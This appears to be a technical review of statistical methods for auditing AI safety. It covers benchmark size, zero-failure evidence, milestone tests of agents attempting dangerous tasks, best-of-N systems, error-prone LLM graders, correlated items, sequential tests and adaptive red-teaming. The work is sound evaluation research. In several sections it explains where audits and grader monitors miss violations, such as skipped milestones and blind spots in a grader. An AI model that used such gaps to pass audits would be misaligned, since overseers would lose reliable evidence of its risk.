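These suites work well for common harms. Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, pointing out that seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. A zero-failure record on AdvBench also shifts the odds toward a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by more than a factor of ten, a shift that requires only 458 prompts. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any that developers currently make in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But a suite that is large enough for this purpose can still be too small for comparing models. AdvBench, for example, has only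 a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Criticism based only on such comparisons understates what a zero-failure record establishes about a single model.

The suites are far too small to detect rare harms reliably. If a model breaks the rule in 0.1% of queries, it is more likely than not to get through all of StrongREJECT or AdvBench without a violation. None of the eight suites brings false accepts below 5% at that violation rate. At 0.01%, even the largest suite would miss the problem about four times in five.

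These results depend on generous assumptions. Kaur treats the prompts as independent, although many come from shared templates. The eight suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest is a multiple-choice test. The violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. In the stress-testing preprint, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced incoherent text in 6.1% of outputs and Google's Gemma produced almost none, so the comparison changes if incoherent text counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule can make a category of harm common enough for a benchmark to measure.

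A zero-failure record also puts an upper bound on the violation rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The suites therefore do not represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to test whether they do.

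### The evidential ceiling

How much can the best possible test result change an auditor's mind? Kaur calls this the evidential ceiling: the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a given budget. In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate p. The result that argues most strongly for acceptable risk is a zero-failure record, which multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

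[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ,

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. With 520 prompts, p at 0.1% and r at ½, this factor is 0.77. An auditor who began with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the model has the higher rate. By the data-processing inequality, no rescoring or summary of the same outputs can do better.

The formula also gives the lowest rate at which a benchmark is useful. If the auditor can afford N prompts and wants to multiply the odds of elevated risk by at most τ, this rate is approximately

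p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000 and both τ and r at ½, the violation rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one violation in 72,000 queries. Below that rate, 100,000 queries without a violation would not halve the odds.

This boundary depends heavily on τ and r. If the acceptable model never breaks the rule, the boundary falls by half. If the auditor wants to shift the odds by a factor of 100, it rises to about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur suggests deriving τ from how harmful each error is. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay needs that hundredfold shift. It takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

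The true rates for chemical, biological and similar risks are mostly unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that any particular harm lies below the boundary. If one does, Kaur recommends that regulators ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Both conclusions apply to a fixed number of roughly independent trials, so adaptive attacks that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply could change the calculation.

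Engineers of safety-critical software reached the same limit decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993) calculated that after any failure-free period, an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that the system will last as long again. Such an observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011) later wrote that cheaper computing had made very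 long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the method of checking answers then mattered more. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can establish varies from system to system.

### When a zero-failure record outweighs a violation

Kaur shows that the rates being compared determine whether one violation is stronger evidence than hundreds of clean outputs. When the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, a record with no violations and a record with exactly one carry equal weight if the elevated rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is 0.133%.

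Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 0.1%. Zero failures in 520 prompts is about 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate, while exactly one failure is only 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, zero failures is 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and exactly one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

In Kaur's main example, where the elevated rate is 1%, a zero-failure record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single violation, measured on a logarithmic scale. This ratio is easy to misread because both results favor the lower rate. A model with a 1% violation rate would produce about five violations in 520 prompts, so a single violation is fewer than expected. With 520 prompts, a single violation counts against the model and is outweighed by a zero-failure record only when the elevated rate is between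 about 0.133% and 0.267%.

These comparisons are about how often a model breaks a rule. If the question is whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproduced example is almost enough to show that it can, but a record of zero failures is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Agents that can try many times

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may get hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task. Agents rarely complete the whole task in tests, so evaluators sometimes divide it into milestones and start the agent at each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task with four milestones. Each model made ten unguided attempts per milestone and failed all forty.

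*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026, preprint) calculates how many deployment attempts such a record covers. In its model, the agent must pass the milestones in order, and each attempt at a milestone uses one unit of a fixed budget. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. The auditor wants the chance of completing the task within the budget to be at most 1%, and accepts a 2.5% chance of certifying this when it is false.

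If the agent succeeds at each milestone with probability p, it fails forty times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so forty straight failures do not rule out success rates up to that level. Under full reset, the agent must succeed four times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006% when p is 8.8%. Such a run can start at B − 3 places in a budget of B attempts, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

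Under full retention, the four successes can come at any time. Four successes can be arranged in ten attempts in 210 ways, only seven of which are unbroken runs. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of completion is about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same forty failures are enough evidence for only ten attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that unequal success rates across the milestones would not weaken either the 169-attempt or the ten-attempt result.

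The difference is much larger with larger budgets. To certify that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures in testing under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. The 16 million figure is within about 4% of the minimum for any valid method.

Using milestones greatly reduces the number of tests an auditor needs. From the forty failures, the auditor can conclude that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial is at most about 0.006%. An auditor who observed only complete trials would need about 61,000 failures to show the same. The milestone method needs fewer tests because it multiplies four small probabilities, which is valid only under strong assumptions. The agent must not skip milestones or find another route to the goal. Its chance of success at each milestone, whatever has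 happened before, must also be no higher in deployment than in the test.

An average success rate is not enough for this last condition. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that works at every milestone, and that in the others it always fails. Tests from fresh starts would show a 5% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 5%. The audit cannot detect this problem because it tests each milestone separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

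False rejects are a problem here too. An agent with a 1% chance of success at each milestone has almost no chance of completing the task within the certified budgets. But it has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in forty tests, in which case the rule certifies nothing. When the preprint calculates the minimum numbers of tests, it requires certification only for an agent that never succeeds at any milestone.

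### Systems that return the best of N outputs

Some AI systems generate N candidate answers, score them and return the one with the highest score. This can make rare violations common. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 breaks a rule, but the scorer always ranks such a candidate highest. With N = 1,000, the system returns a violation in about 9.5% of queries. An auditor who tests 299 single candidates would most likely see no violations.

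Testing the complete system takes fewer queries than testing candidates one at a time, but about as many candidates. To keep false accepts at 5%, an auditor needs 30 queries to the complete system, which generates 30,000 candidates to answer them. An auditor who tests candidates one at a time needs 29,956 candidates.

*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026, preprint) proves a general version of this limit for estimates of how often the returned answer is correct. The proof compares two systems that differ only among the top 1/N of candidates by score. In that group, half the answers are correct for one system and slightly more, ½ + δ, for the other. Only one candidate in N falls into that group, so the KL divergence per candidate is at most 4δ²/N. But at least 63% of the returned answers come from that group, so the difference affects accuracy in deployment. The number of candidates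 an auditor needs therefore grows in proportion to N, even if the auditor knows every score and can check every answer.

Checking whether answers are correct often takes the most work, but the number of checks needed to estimate reliability for every search size up to N grows only with ln N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the required number of candidates by about 100 but slightly less than doubles the number of checks. The auditor keeps the number of checks this low by using the answers' scores to choose which ones to check. The lower bounds hold even if earlier results guide this choice, but they assume that the system generates candidates independently. The method that matches these bounds also requires the auditor to know how the scores are distributed.

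Average success rates from small searches can be a poor guide to the results of larger ones. Fitas examined a code-generation benchmark on which the smaller of two models gave a correct program 71.5% of the time when it returned the best of 100 candidates. Its average success rates for searches of one to eight candidates would have been consistent with any result from 18.6% to 99.2% for the larger search. A larger search can also raise the average success rate while making results worse on particular problems. On a set of 127 mathematical problems, increasing the search from one candidate to 4,096 raised a model's average success rate from 76.8% to 88.2% but lowered its success rate on one problem by 48 percentage points.

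## What happens when the grader makes mistakes or the test items are related?

So far, we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. In practice, the grader is often another language model, because reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive. The auditor bases the verdict on the grader's labels, each of which depends only on the output and perhaps on some randomness in the grader. By the data-processing inequality, the labels of a compliant and a non-compliant model therefore cannot differ by more than their outputs do, so an imperfect grader can raise the minimum number of queries but never lower it.

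Two rates describe such a grader. The hit rate t is the share of violations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If a model breaks the rule on a share p of queries, the grader flags a share

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

The earlier lower bounds still hold with these flagged rates in place of the violation rates, provided t and f are the same for both models and the grader's errors on different outputs are independent.

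Suppose a grader with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% labels conversations from the two chatbots, whose true violation rates are 1% and 2%. It flags 5.85% of the first chatbot's conversations and 6.7% of the second's. Compared with a perfect grader, the KL divergence per conversation falls from 0.00312 to 0.00060, so the data-processing bound for false-accept and false-reject rates of 5% rises from about 850 conversations to about 4,400. By the normal approximation, the best fixed-size test needs about 8,800 conversations, up from 1,552 with a perfect grader.

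Most of this increase comes from false alarms. The bound would be about 950 if the grader missed 10% of violations but never raised a false alarm, and about 3,600 if it caught every violation but had a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 conversations, the 2% chatbot commits about ten more violations than the 1% chatbot, whose violation count has a standard deviation of about three. The grader flags an average of 8.5 more conversations for the 2% chatbot, but the 1% chatbot's flag count has a standard deviation of more than seven.

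An auditor who treated the flagged share as the violation rate would also reject both chatbots. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same bias in accuracy scores, using a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With that grader, a model with 20% accuracy scores 42% on average, and one with 95% accuracy scores 87%. An auditor who knows t and f can remove the bias by solving the formula for p, which gives (flagged share − f)/(t − f). The correction doesn't reduce the number of queries needed, because dividing by t − f magnifies the noise along with the signal.

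### False alarms are worst when violations are rare

Suppose the compliant model never breaks the rule and the non-compliant one breaks it on 0.1% of queries. With a perfect grader, accepting a model only if it passes 2,995 queries without a failure keeps false accepts at 5%. Now suppose the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. It flags 1% of the compliant model's outputs and 1.089% of the non-compliant model's. With false accepts and false rejects both at 5%, the lower bound is about 70,000 queries, and a fixed-size test needs about 141,000.

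With a perfect grader, a single violation is enough to reject the model. With false alarms, a single flag proves nothing, and the auditor has to detect a small rise in a rate that is already above zero. When violations are much rarer than false alarms, the KL divergence per query is approximately

(t − f)²p1² / (2f(1 − f)),

so the number of queries grows as 1/p1² instead of 1/p1. What matters is how f compares with p1. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, a tenth of the violation rate, the bound would be only about 4,000 queries.

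The table gives the number of queries needed for 5% errors when the compliant model never breaks the rule. The last column gives lower bounds on this number, and the others give numbers of queries that are enough.

| Non-compliant violation rate | Perfect grader | 90% hits, no false alarms | 90% hits, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 332 | about 1,030 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | about 70,000 |
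| 0.01% | 29,956 | 33,285 | about 6.7 million |

### What human review can restore

If people check every flagged output and make no mistakes, they remove the false alarms, and the auditor needs only the numbers in the third column. This checking takes little work, because the grader flags only about 33 of 3,328 outputs from a compliant model. For the 1% and 2% chatbots, reviewers would read about 6% of conversations, and the bound would fall from 4,400 to about 950.

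Reviewers never see the violations that the grader misses. If the grader misses one in ten at random, the auditor needs only about 11% more queries. But the grader may miss a whole category of violations, such as forbidden advice in a language it handles poorly. More queries would not reveal those violations, because none of them would reach a reviewer.

The auditor therefore needs evidence about the hit rate, which is hard to get when violations are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a grader catches at least 90% of violations, it has to catch 29 out of 29. At a violation rate of 0.1%, people would have to label about 29,000 random outputs to find that many. Running the whole audit by hand would take about a tenth of that effort. An auditor can write violations or collect them elsewhere, but then has to assume that the grader detects the model's own violations equally well.

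### When the auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates

Feng and colleagues propose a test that takes uncertainty about t and f into account. People label a small set of outputs, and the grader labels both that set and a much larger one. The test has three steps:

1. The auditor compares the two kinds of label on the small set to estimate t and f.
2. The auditor converts the violation rate that the model must stay below, L, into a flagged rate r = f + (t − f)L.
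3. The auditor accepts the model only if the flagged share of the large set is below r by a safety margin. For a 5% limit on false accepts, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.

The squared standard error is

r(1 − r)/N + L²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀,

where N is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violations and acceptable outputs in the small set. The terms with n₁ and n₀ reflect the uncertainty about t and f. They stay the same however large N becomes, so extra grader labels eventually stop reducing false rejects. An auditor who knew t and f exactly would not face this limit, and Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap".

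The theorem limits the false-accept rate to the chosen level plus terms of order 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with unspecified constants. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee that the preprint describes. With five hand-labelled violations, 1/√n₁ is 0.45, far larger than the 5% limit. The preprint acknowledges that its normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures. If the violation rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 hand-labelled outputs contain no violations, in which case the auditor would have no data for estimating the hit rate.

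An auditor could also ignore the grader and test the hand labels alone. For large samples, the grader-based test has fewer false rejects than this simpler test exactly when

(t − f)² > [L²t(1 − t)/p + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / (p(1 − p)).

For a chatbot with a 1% violation rate, a limit L of 2%, and a grader with 90% hits and 1% false alarms, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 1.33, so hand labels alone do better, even if grader labels are free and unlimited. To use the grader, the auditor has to subtract its false alarms, and estimating a 1% false-alarm rate takes about as many hand labels as estimating a 1% violation rate directly. This grader would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.45%.

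In their preprint, Feng and colleagues simulated much more common failures, using a limit of 25%, 100 hand labels and 10,000 grader labels. They fixed the grader's hit rate at 95% and raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 75%. They report false accepts below 5% throughout. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their test produced far fewer false rejects than hand labels alone, but at 50% it produced as many or more.

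They also tested small language models as classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech. Two of their examples show how much the verdict can depend on a few hand labels. One classifier was wrong on 41% of posts, above the 30% limit, so the test should have rejected it. In one sample of 25 hand-labelled posts, the grader appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 52.9%, which raised the converted limit r to 67%. The grader had flagged only 44.7% of posts, so the grader-based test wrongly accepted the classifier, while the hand labels alone gave the right verdict. In another sample of 25, the classifier made only three mistakes by chance, so the hand labels alone led to a false accept, while the grader-based test correctly rejected the classifier.

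Prediction-powered inference, an existing method, usually produced fewer false rejects than the new test. The existing method starts from the failure rate in the hand-labelled set and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's flagged rates in the two sets. Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because its estimates of t and f show what is wrong with a grader. Prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice for an auditor who mainly wants to label fewer items by hand.

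### Asking the same grader ten times

Asking the grader about each output several times and taking a majority vote works well to reduce grading errors only if the errors are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined sets of ten ratings of the same item by the same model. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

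These figures come from a formula in survey statistics that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965. Suppose n observations come in groups of m, and any two observations in the same group have correlation ρ. This correlation is also the share of the total variance that lies between groups. For estimating an average, the observations are worth about

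n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is called the effective sample size. The denominator is the design effect. As m grows, the value of each group approaches 1/ρ, so a grader with ρ = 0.5 never gives more than two independent opinions on an output.

### Many answers to few prompts

The same formula applies when an auditor sends each prompt several times. With 100 prompts, ten samples each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 outputs give as much information as about 182 independent tests. Doubling the samples per prompt raises this to only 190, and more samples can never raise it above 200. To match the 1,567 independent conversations in the best fixed-size plan for the 1% and 2% chatbots, the auditor would need about 8,620 outputs from 862 prompts. If the grader also had a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its labels had the same correlation, the auditor would need about 48,000 outputs.

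Repeated samples add so little because the violation rate covers all the prompts that users might send, and more answers to one prompt provide little information about the others. This loss disappears if the standard covers only a fixed list of prompts and the auditor tests them all. The design effect can also be wrong for comparisons between models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a preprint on when language models name individual people, sent the same prompts to every model, which made the comparisons more precise. Applying the design effect would have raised the estimated uncertainty when it should have been lowered.

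### How closely related are real test items?

In preprints from 2026, the measured correlation between related test items ranges from almost none to near-duplication. In *Who Gets Named*, answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

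Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 maths problems at a time from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

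*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation between judgments of the same prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors on Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers and few prompts are repeated.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the correlation from the evaluation's own results. These estimates are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Intervals widened using a value of ρ from separate data contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. But when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the widened intervals with ten templates contained it only 76% of the time. The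 correlation also varies between models, so an auditor cannot safely assume that one model's ρ applies to another.

A test can also avoid estimating ρ. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for systematic errors in models' confidence scores by comparing errors only between answers to different prompts. The test remains valid when answers to the same prompt are dependent.

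### Zero-failure records from related prompts

Kaur points out that correlation makes a zero-failure record more likely, so a non-compliant model passes more often. Suppose a model with a 1% violation rate answers 100 prompts ten times each. If the outputs were independent, it would pass a zero-failure audit about 0.004% of the time. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 182, and substituting that into the zero-failure formula gives a pass rate of 16%.

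Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own violation rate drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, the audited AI passes 5.3% of the time. The result depends on how violations are spread over prompts. If about 2% of prompts produce a violation half the time and the rest never do, the average rate and ρ are almost unchanged, but the AI passes about 14% of the time.

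Developers often leave out the figures an auditor would need for such a calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, and the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

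Even a very small correlation matters if it affects every label in the audit, as when one grader has the same quirk throughout. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* treats all judgments as one group, which limits the effective sample size to 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.001, the audit can never provide more evidence than 1,000 independent queries, fewer than the 1,567 that the fixed-size plan needs for the 1% and 2% chatbots.

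## Can an auditor need fewer queries by choosing them adaptively or stopping early?

So far, the auditor has fixed the number of queries in advance and drawn them all from one source. In a sequential audit, the auditor decides after each query whether to continue, accept or reject. The auditor can also use earlier answers to choose the next input. For the 1% and 2% chatbots, stopping early roughly halves the average number of queries. Choosing inputs well can save far more queries, but only if the auditor knows something about where the model is likely to fail.

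### Wald's test, step by step

Abraham Wald published the standard sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The auditor keeps a running likelihood ratio in favour of the 2% chatbot over the 1% chatbot. The test goes as follows:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After each conversation, the auditor doubles the ratio if there was a violation and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 if there was none.
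3. The auditor rejects if the ratio has reached (1−β)/α, accepts if it has fallen to β/(1−α), and otherwise holds another conversation.

With both error limits at 5%, the two stopping values are 19 and 1/19. The auditor can accept after 291 conversations at the earliest, if none contains a violation. Rejection takes at least five violations, and five are enough if the fifth comes by the 56th conversation.

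The stopping values control the errors because every transcript that leads to rejection is at least 19 times as probable for the 2% chatbot as for the 1% chatbot. The auditor is therefore at least 19 times as likely to reject the 2% chatbot as the 1% chatbot. Since the probability of rejecting the 2% chatbot cannot exceed 1, the false-reject rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument limits false accepts to the same rate. To guarantee at most 5%, an auditor can use 20 and 1/20 as the stopping values instead.

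The test needs an average of approximately 870 conversations for the 1% chatbot and 740 for the 2% chatbot, compared with 1,567 for the best fixed-size plan. It takes longest for chatbots inside the indifference zone. At a violation rate of 1.44%, the average is about 1,330 conversations, and roughly 30% of audits run past 1,567. An auditor with a strict limit on conversations has to give a verdict at that limit even if the test hasn't reached one, which raises the error rates slightly.

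### The lower bound on expected queries

In a sequential audit, the number of queries N is random, so the lower bound applies to its average. Each query to a compliant model adds KL(P0‖P1) on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of compliance. Wald showed that the average total at the moment of stopping is the average number of queries times this amount, as long as the auditor cannot see future answers. That total is the KL divergence between the two transcript distributions. By the data-processing inequality, it is at least the divergence between the two verdicts, d(1−α‖β). So for a compliant model,

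E₀[N] ≥ d(1−α‖β) / KL(P0‖P1),

and by the same argument for a non-compliant model,

E₁[N] ≥ d(1−β‖α) / KL(P1‖P0).

With both error limits at 5%, the bounds for the two chatbots are 850 and 677 conversations, the same as for fixed-size audits, but here each bound applies to the average number of conversations needed for one chatbot. Wald's test comes close to both bounds, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates has a lower average for either chatbot.

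Early stopping saves only a constant factor because it doesn't change how much evidence each query provides. It avoids the excess evidence that a fixed-size audit collects on easy transcripts. The sequential rows below give lower bounds on the average number of queries.

| | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% | Both errors 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test (normal approximation) | 1,552 | 3,104 | 5,478 |
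| Sequential audit of the 1% chatbot | 850 | 1,444 | 2,210 |
| Sequential audit of the 2% chatbot | 677 | 1,151 | 1,761 |

The factor never exceeds about 3.6 for the 1% chatbot and 4.5 for the 2% chatbot, however strict the limits become. A small gap between the models also still requires many conversations. Telling a 1% violation rate from a 1.1% rate takes at least 56,000 on average, about half as many as with a fixed-size test.

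When compliant models never break the rule, stopping early saves queries only on noncompliant models. The auditor still needs 299 clean answers to rule out a 1% violation rate, but if they stop at the first violation, they send a model with that rate only 95 queries on average.

### Why repeated looks at a p-value break the guarantee

Many auditors already stop early informally, by checking results as they come in and stopping once they look significant. Suppose an auditor of the 1% chatbot computes a p-value after every conversation, which is the probability that a chatbot with a 1% violation rate would produce at least as many violations as the auditor has seen so far. If the auditor rejects as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, one violation in the first five conversations is enough to reject, and so is a second violation by the 35th. The false-reject rate has already reached 8.3% after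 35 conversations.

The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis keeps rising with every further look at the p-value. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* warns that continuous checking is certain to reject a true null eventually. This happens because the p-value cutoff stays a roughly constant number of standard deviations above the expected count, and the running count eventually exceeds it.

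The likelihood ratio behaves differently, because it can be treated as the money in a bet. Suppose the auditor starts with £1 and stakes all the money on each conversation. A violation doubles the money, and a clean conversation reduces it by about 1%. The bet is fair against the 1% chatbot, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. By Ville's inequality, a player in a fair game who can never go into debt has at most a 1/20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. An auditor who rejects at £20 can therefore check the total after every conversation and still keep false rejects at or below 5%.

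Statisticians call the result of such a bet an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a preprint on choosing a model's settings, explains that e-values from successive rounds can be multiplied without losing their guarantee, whereas p-values lose theirs once earlier results influence when to stop. The preprint *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the likelihood-ratio version is Wald's test without the lower stopping value. Such a test never accepts anything, so an auditor who also wants to accept models needs either a second bet in the opposite direction or Wald's lower stopping value.

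### How much an adaptive choice of inputs can gain

Suppose now that the auditor chooses each input after reading the earlier answers. The probability of a transcript is a product of two kinds of factor, the auditor's probability of choosing each input and the model's probability of giving each answer. The auditor follows the same strategy whichever model is behind the interface, so the choice probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio. What remains is one term per answer. Taking averages gives the chain rule for the transcript:

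KL(transcripts) = Σₓ E₀[Nₓ] × KLₓ.

Here Nₓ is the number of times the auditor sends input x, and KLₓ is the divergence between the compliant and the non-compliant model's answers to x. By the data-processing inequality, this sum is at least d(1−α‖β). Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier proved this change-of-measure lemma in 2016 for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Since no query adds more than the largest KLₓ,

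E₀[N] ≥ d(1−α‖β) / maxₓ KLₓ.

No strategy can beat this bound for a given pair of models. The formula assumes that each answer depends only on the current input. If answers also depend on earlier queries, the maximum runs over histories as well as inputs.

An auditor can learn much more from the most revealing input than from an average one. Suppose 5% of conversations are about medication, and the compliant chatbot gives forbidden advice in 20% of those while the non-compliant one does so in 40%. Neither gives it in other conversations, so their overall rates are again 1% and 2%. With random conversations, the bound for the compliant chatbot is 850 conversations if the auditor records only violations and 579 if the auditor also records the topic. If the auditor asks only about medication, the bound falls to 29.

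An auditor rarely knows in advance which topic a non-compliant chatbot fails on. Suppose there are twenty equally common topics. The compliant chatbot breaks the rule in 1% of conversations on every topic, while the non-compliant one breaks it in 21% of conversations on one topic and 1% on the other nineteen. To accept a compliant chatbot, the auditor has to rule out the 21% rate on every topic. The lemma, applied to each topic separately, requires an average of about 14 queries per topic, or 275 in total. Splitting the queries evenly in advance is already the best allocation, so choosing topics adaptively doesn't reduce the number needed here.

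Adaptive choice helps a great deal when the chatbot is non-compliant, because the auditor can concentrate on a topic once it looks suspicious. Each query then yields 0.461 units of KL divergence, compared with 0.023 when queries are spread evenly. Herman Chernoff described the general method in 1959. After each answer, the auditor finds the hypothesis that the transcript supports best, then draws the next query from the mix of inputs that best separates it from the closest hypothesis with the opposite verdict. As the error limits shrink, no other strategy needs substantially fewer queries on average than this one.

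In the example, making the limit on false rejects ten times stricter eventually adds about 5 queries for a non-compliant chatbot under Chernoff's recipe, compared with 100 when queries are spread evenly. Making the limit on false accepts ten times stricter adds about 239 queries for a compliant chatbot under either method. These figures exclude the initial search for the suspicious topic, which can take up most of the queries when the error limits are moderate.

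### Separation between models matters more than attack success

Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour on purpose, choose their queries adaptively all the time. Kaur extends the analysis of zero-failure records to such work by treating a whole testing procedure as one trial. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits harm from a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. A trial that elicits nothing then provides

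κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence for acceptable risk, where one bit doubles the odds.

If a campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model (q₁) and 0.1 against a safe one (q₀), one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence and multiplies the odds of acceptable risk by nine. A passive benchmark distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from 0.05% needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If both q₁ and q₀ are 0.9, the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, so a failure gives zero bits. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns give 2.92 bits, less than one failure at 0.9 and 0.1. An attack success rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

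The two error rates also follow from q₁ and q₀. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one campaign has a 10% chance of each error. Taking the majority verdict of three independent campaigns reduces both to 2.8%. A fixed-size benchmark needs about 31,500 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% with both error rates at 5%.

The chain rule still applies to these campaigns. For an acceptable model, a campaign of 100 prompts has a total KL divergence of at least 1.76, or an average of at least 0.0176 per prompt. That is about 115 times what a prompt from the passive benchmark provides. The red-teamers would have to find inputs on which safe and unsafe models behave that differently.

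Kaur chose the rates to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. To measure q₁, the auditor needs a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability. As with a grader's hit rate, it takes 29 successes out of 29 to show that q₁ is at least 0.9, so measuring the procedure can take more work than using it. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

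### Audits that hunt for weak spots with a guarantee

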